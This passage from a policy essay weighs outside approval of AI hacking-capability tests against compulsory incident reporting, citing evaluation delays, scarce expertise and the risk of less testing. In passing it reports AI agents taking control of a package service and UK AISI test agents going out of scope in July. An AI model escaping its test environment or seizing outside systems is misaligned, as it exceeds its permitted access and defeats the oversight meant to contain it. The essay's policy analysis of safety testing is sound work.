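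The most obvious objection to requiring approval is delay. Evaluators sometimes get only five days with a model before its release, so a two-day approval would use 40 per cent of that time. One way round this, suggested by the military's treatment of red-team tools, is to approve the test environment once and let evaluators reuse it. The approval would have to lapse whenever anyone changed the network, and evaluators would still need an automatic check before each run.

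Expertise is harder to find. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* suggests how few people the EU has for this work, and they have to cover all of AI safety. UK AISI is one of the few public bodies with the skills to judge a test environment, and its own tests went out of scope in July. Private testing firms also have the skills, but they compete with one another and depend on the developers for business. An approving body would probably have to start small, with tests that combine disabled safeguards with some route to the internet.

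Outside approval could also lead to less testing. If a developer needs permission to test a model's hacking ability but not to release the model, the easiest course is to test less, and the public then gets a model whose abilities nobody has measured. This is a serious objection to a rule that covers only the tests, but a much weaker one if the law also requires developers to measure hacking ability before release.

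Compulsory reporting avoids most of these problems because it doesn't delay tests and needs few experts. It comes too late to prevent the first break, but it could help prevent later ones. OpenAI staff had known since 5 July that agents had taken control of the package service, but Anthropic searched its old transcripts only after OpenAI went public on 21 July. If OpenAI had been required to report the break within 72 hours to a body that warned other developers, Anthropic might have started its search about two weeks earlier, before the UK institute's agents went out of scope on 25 July.
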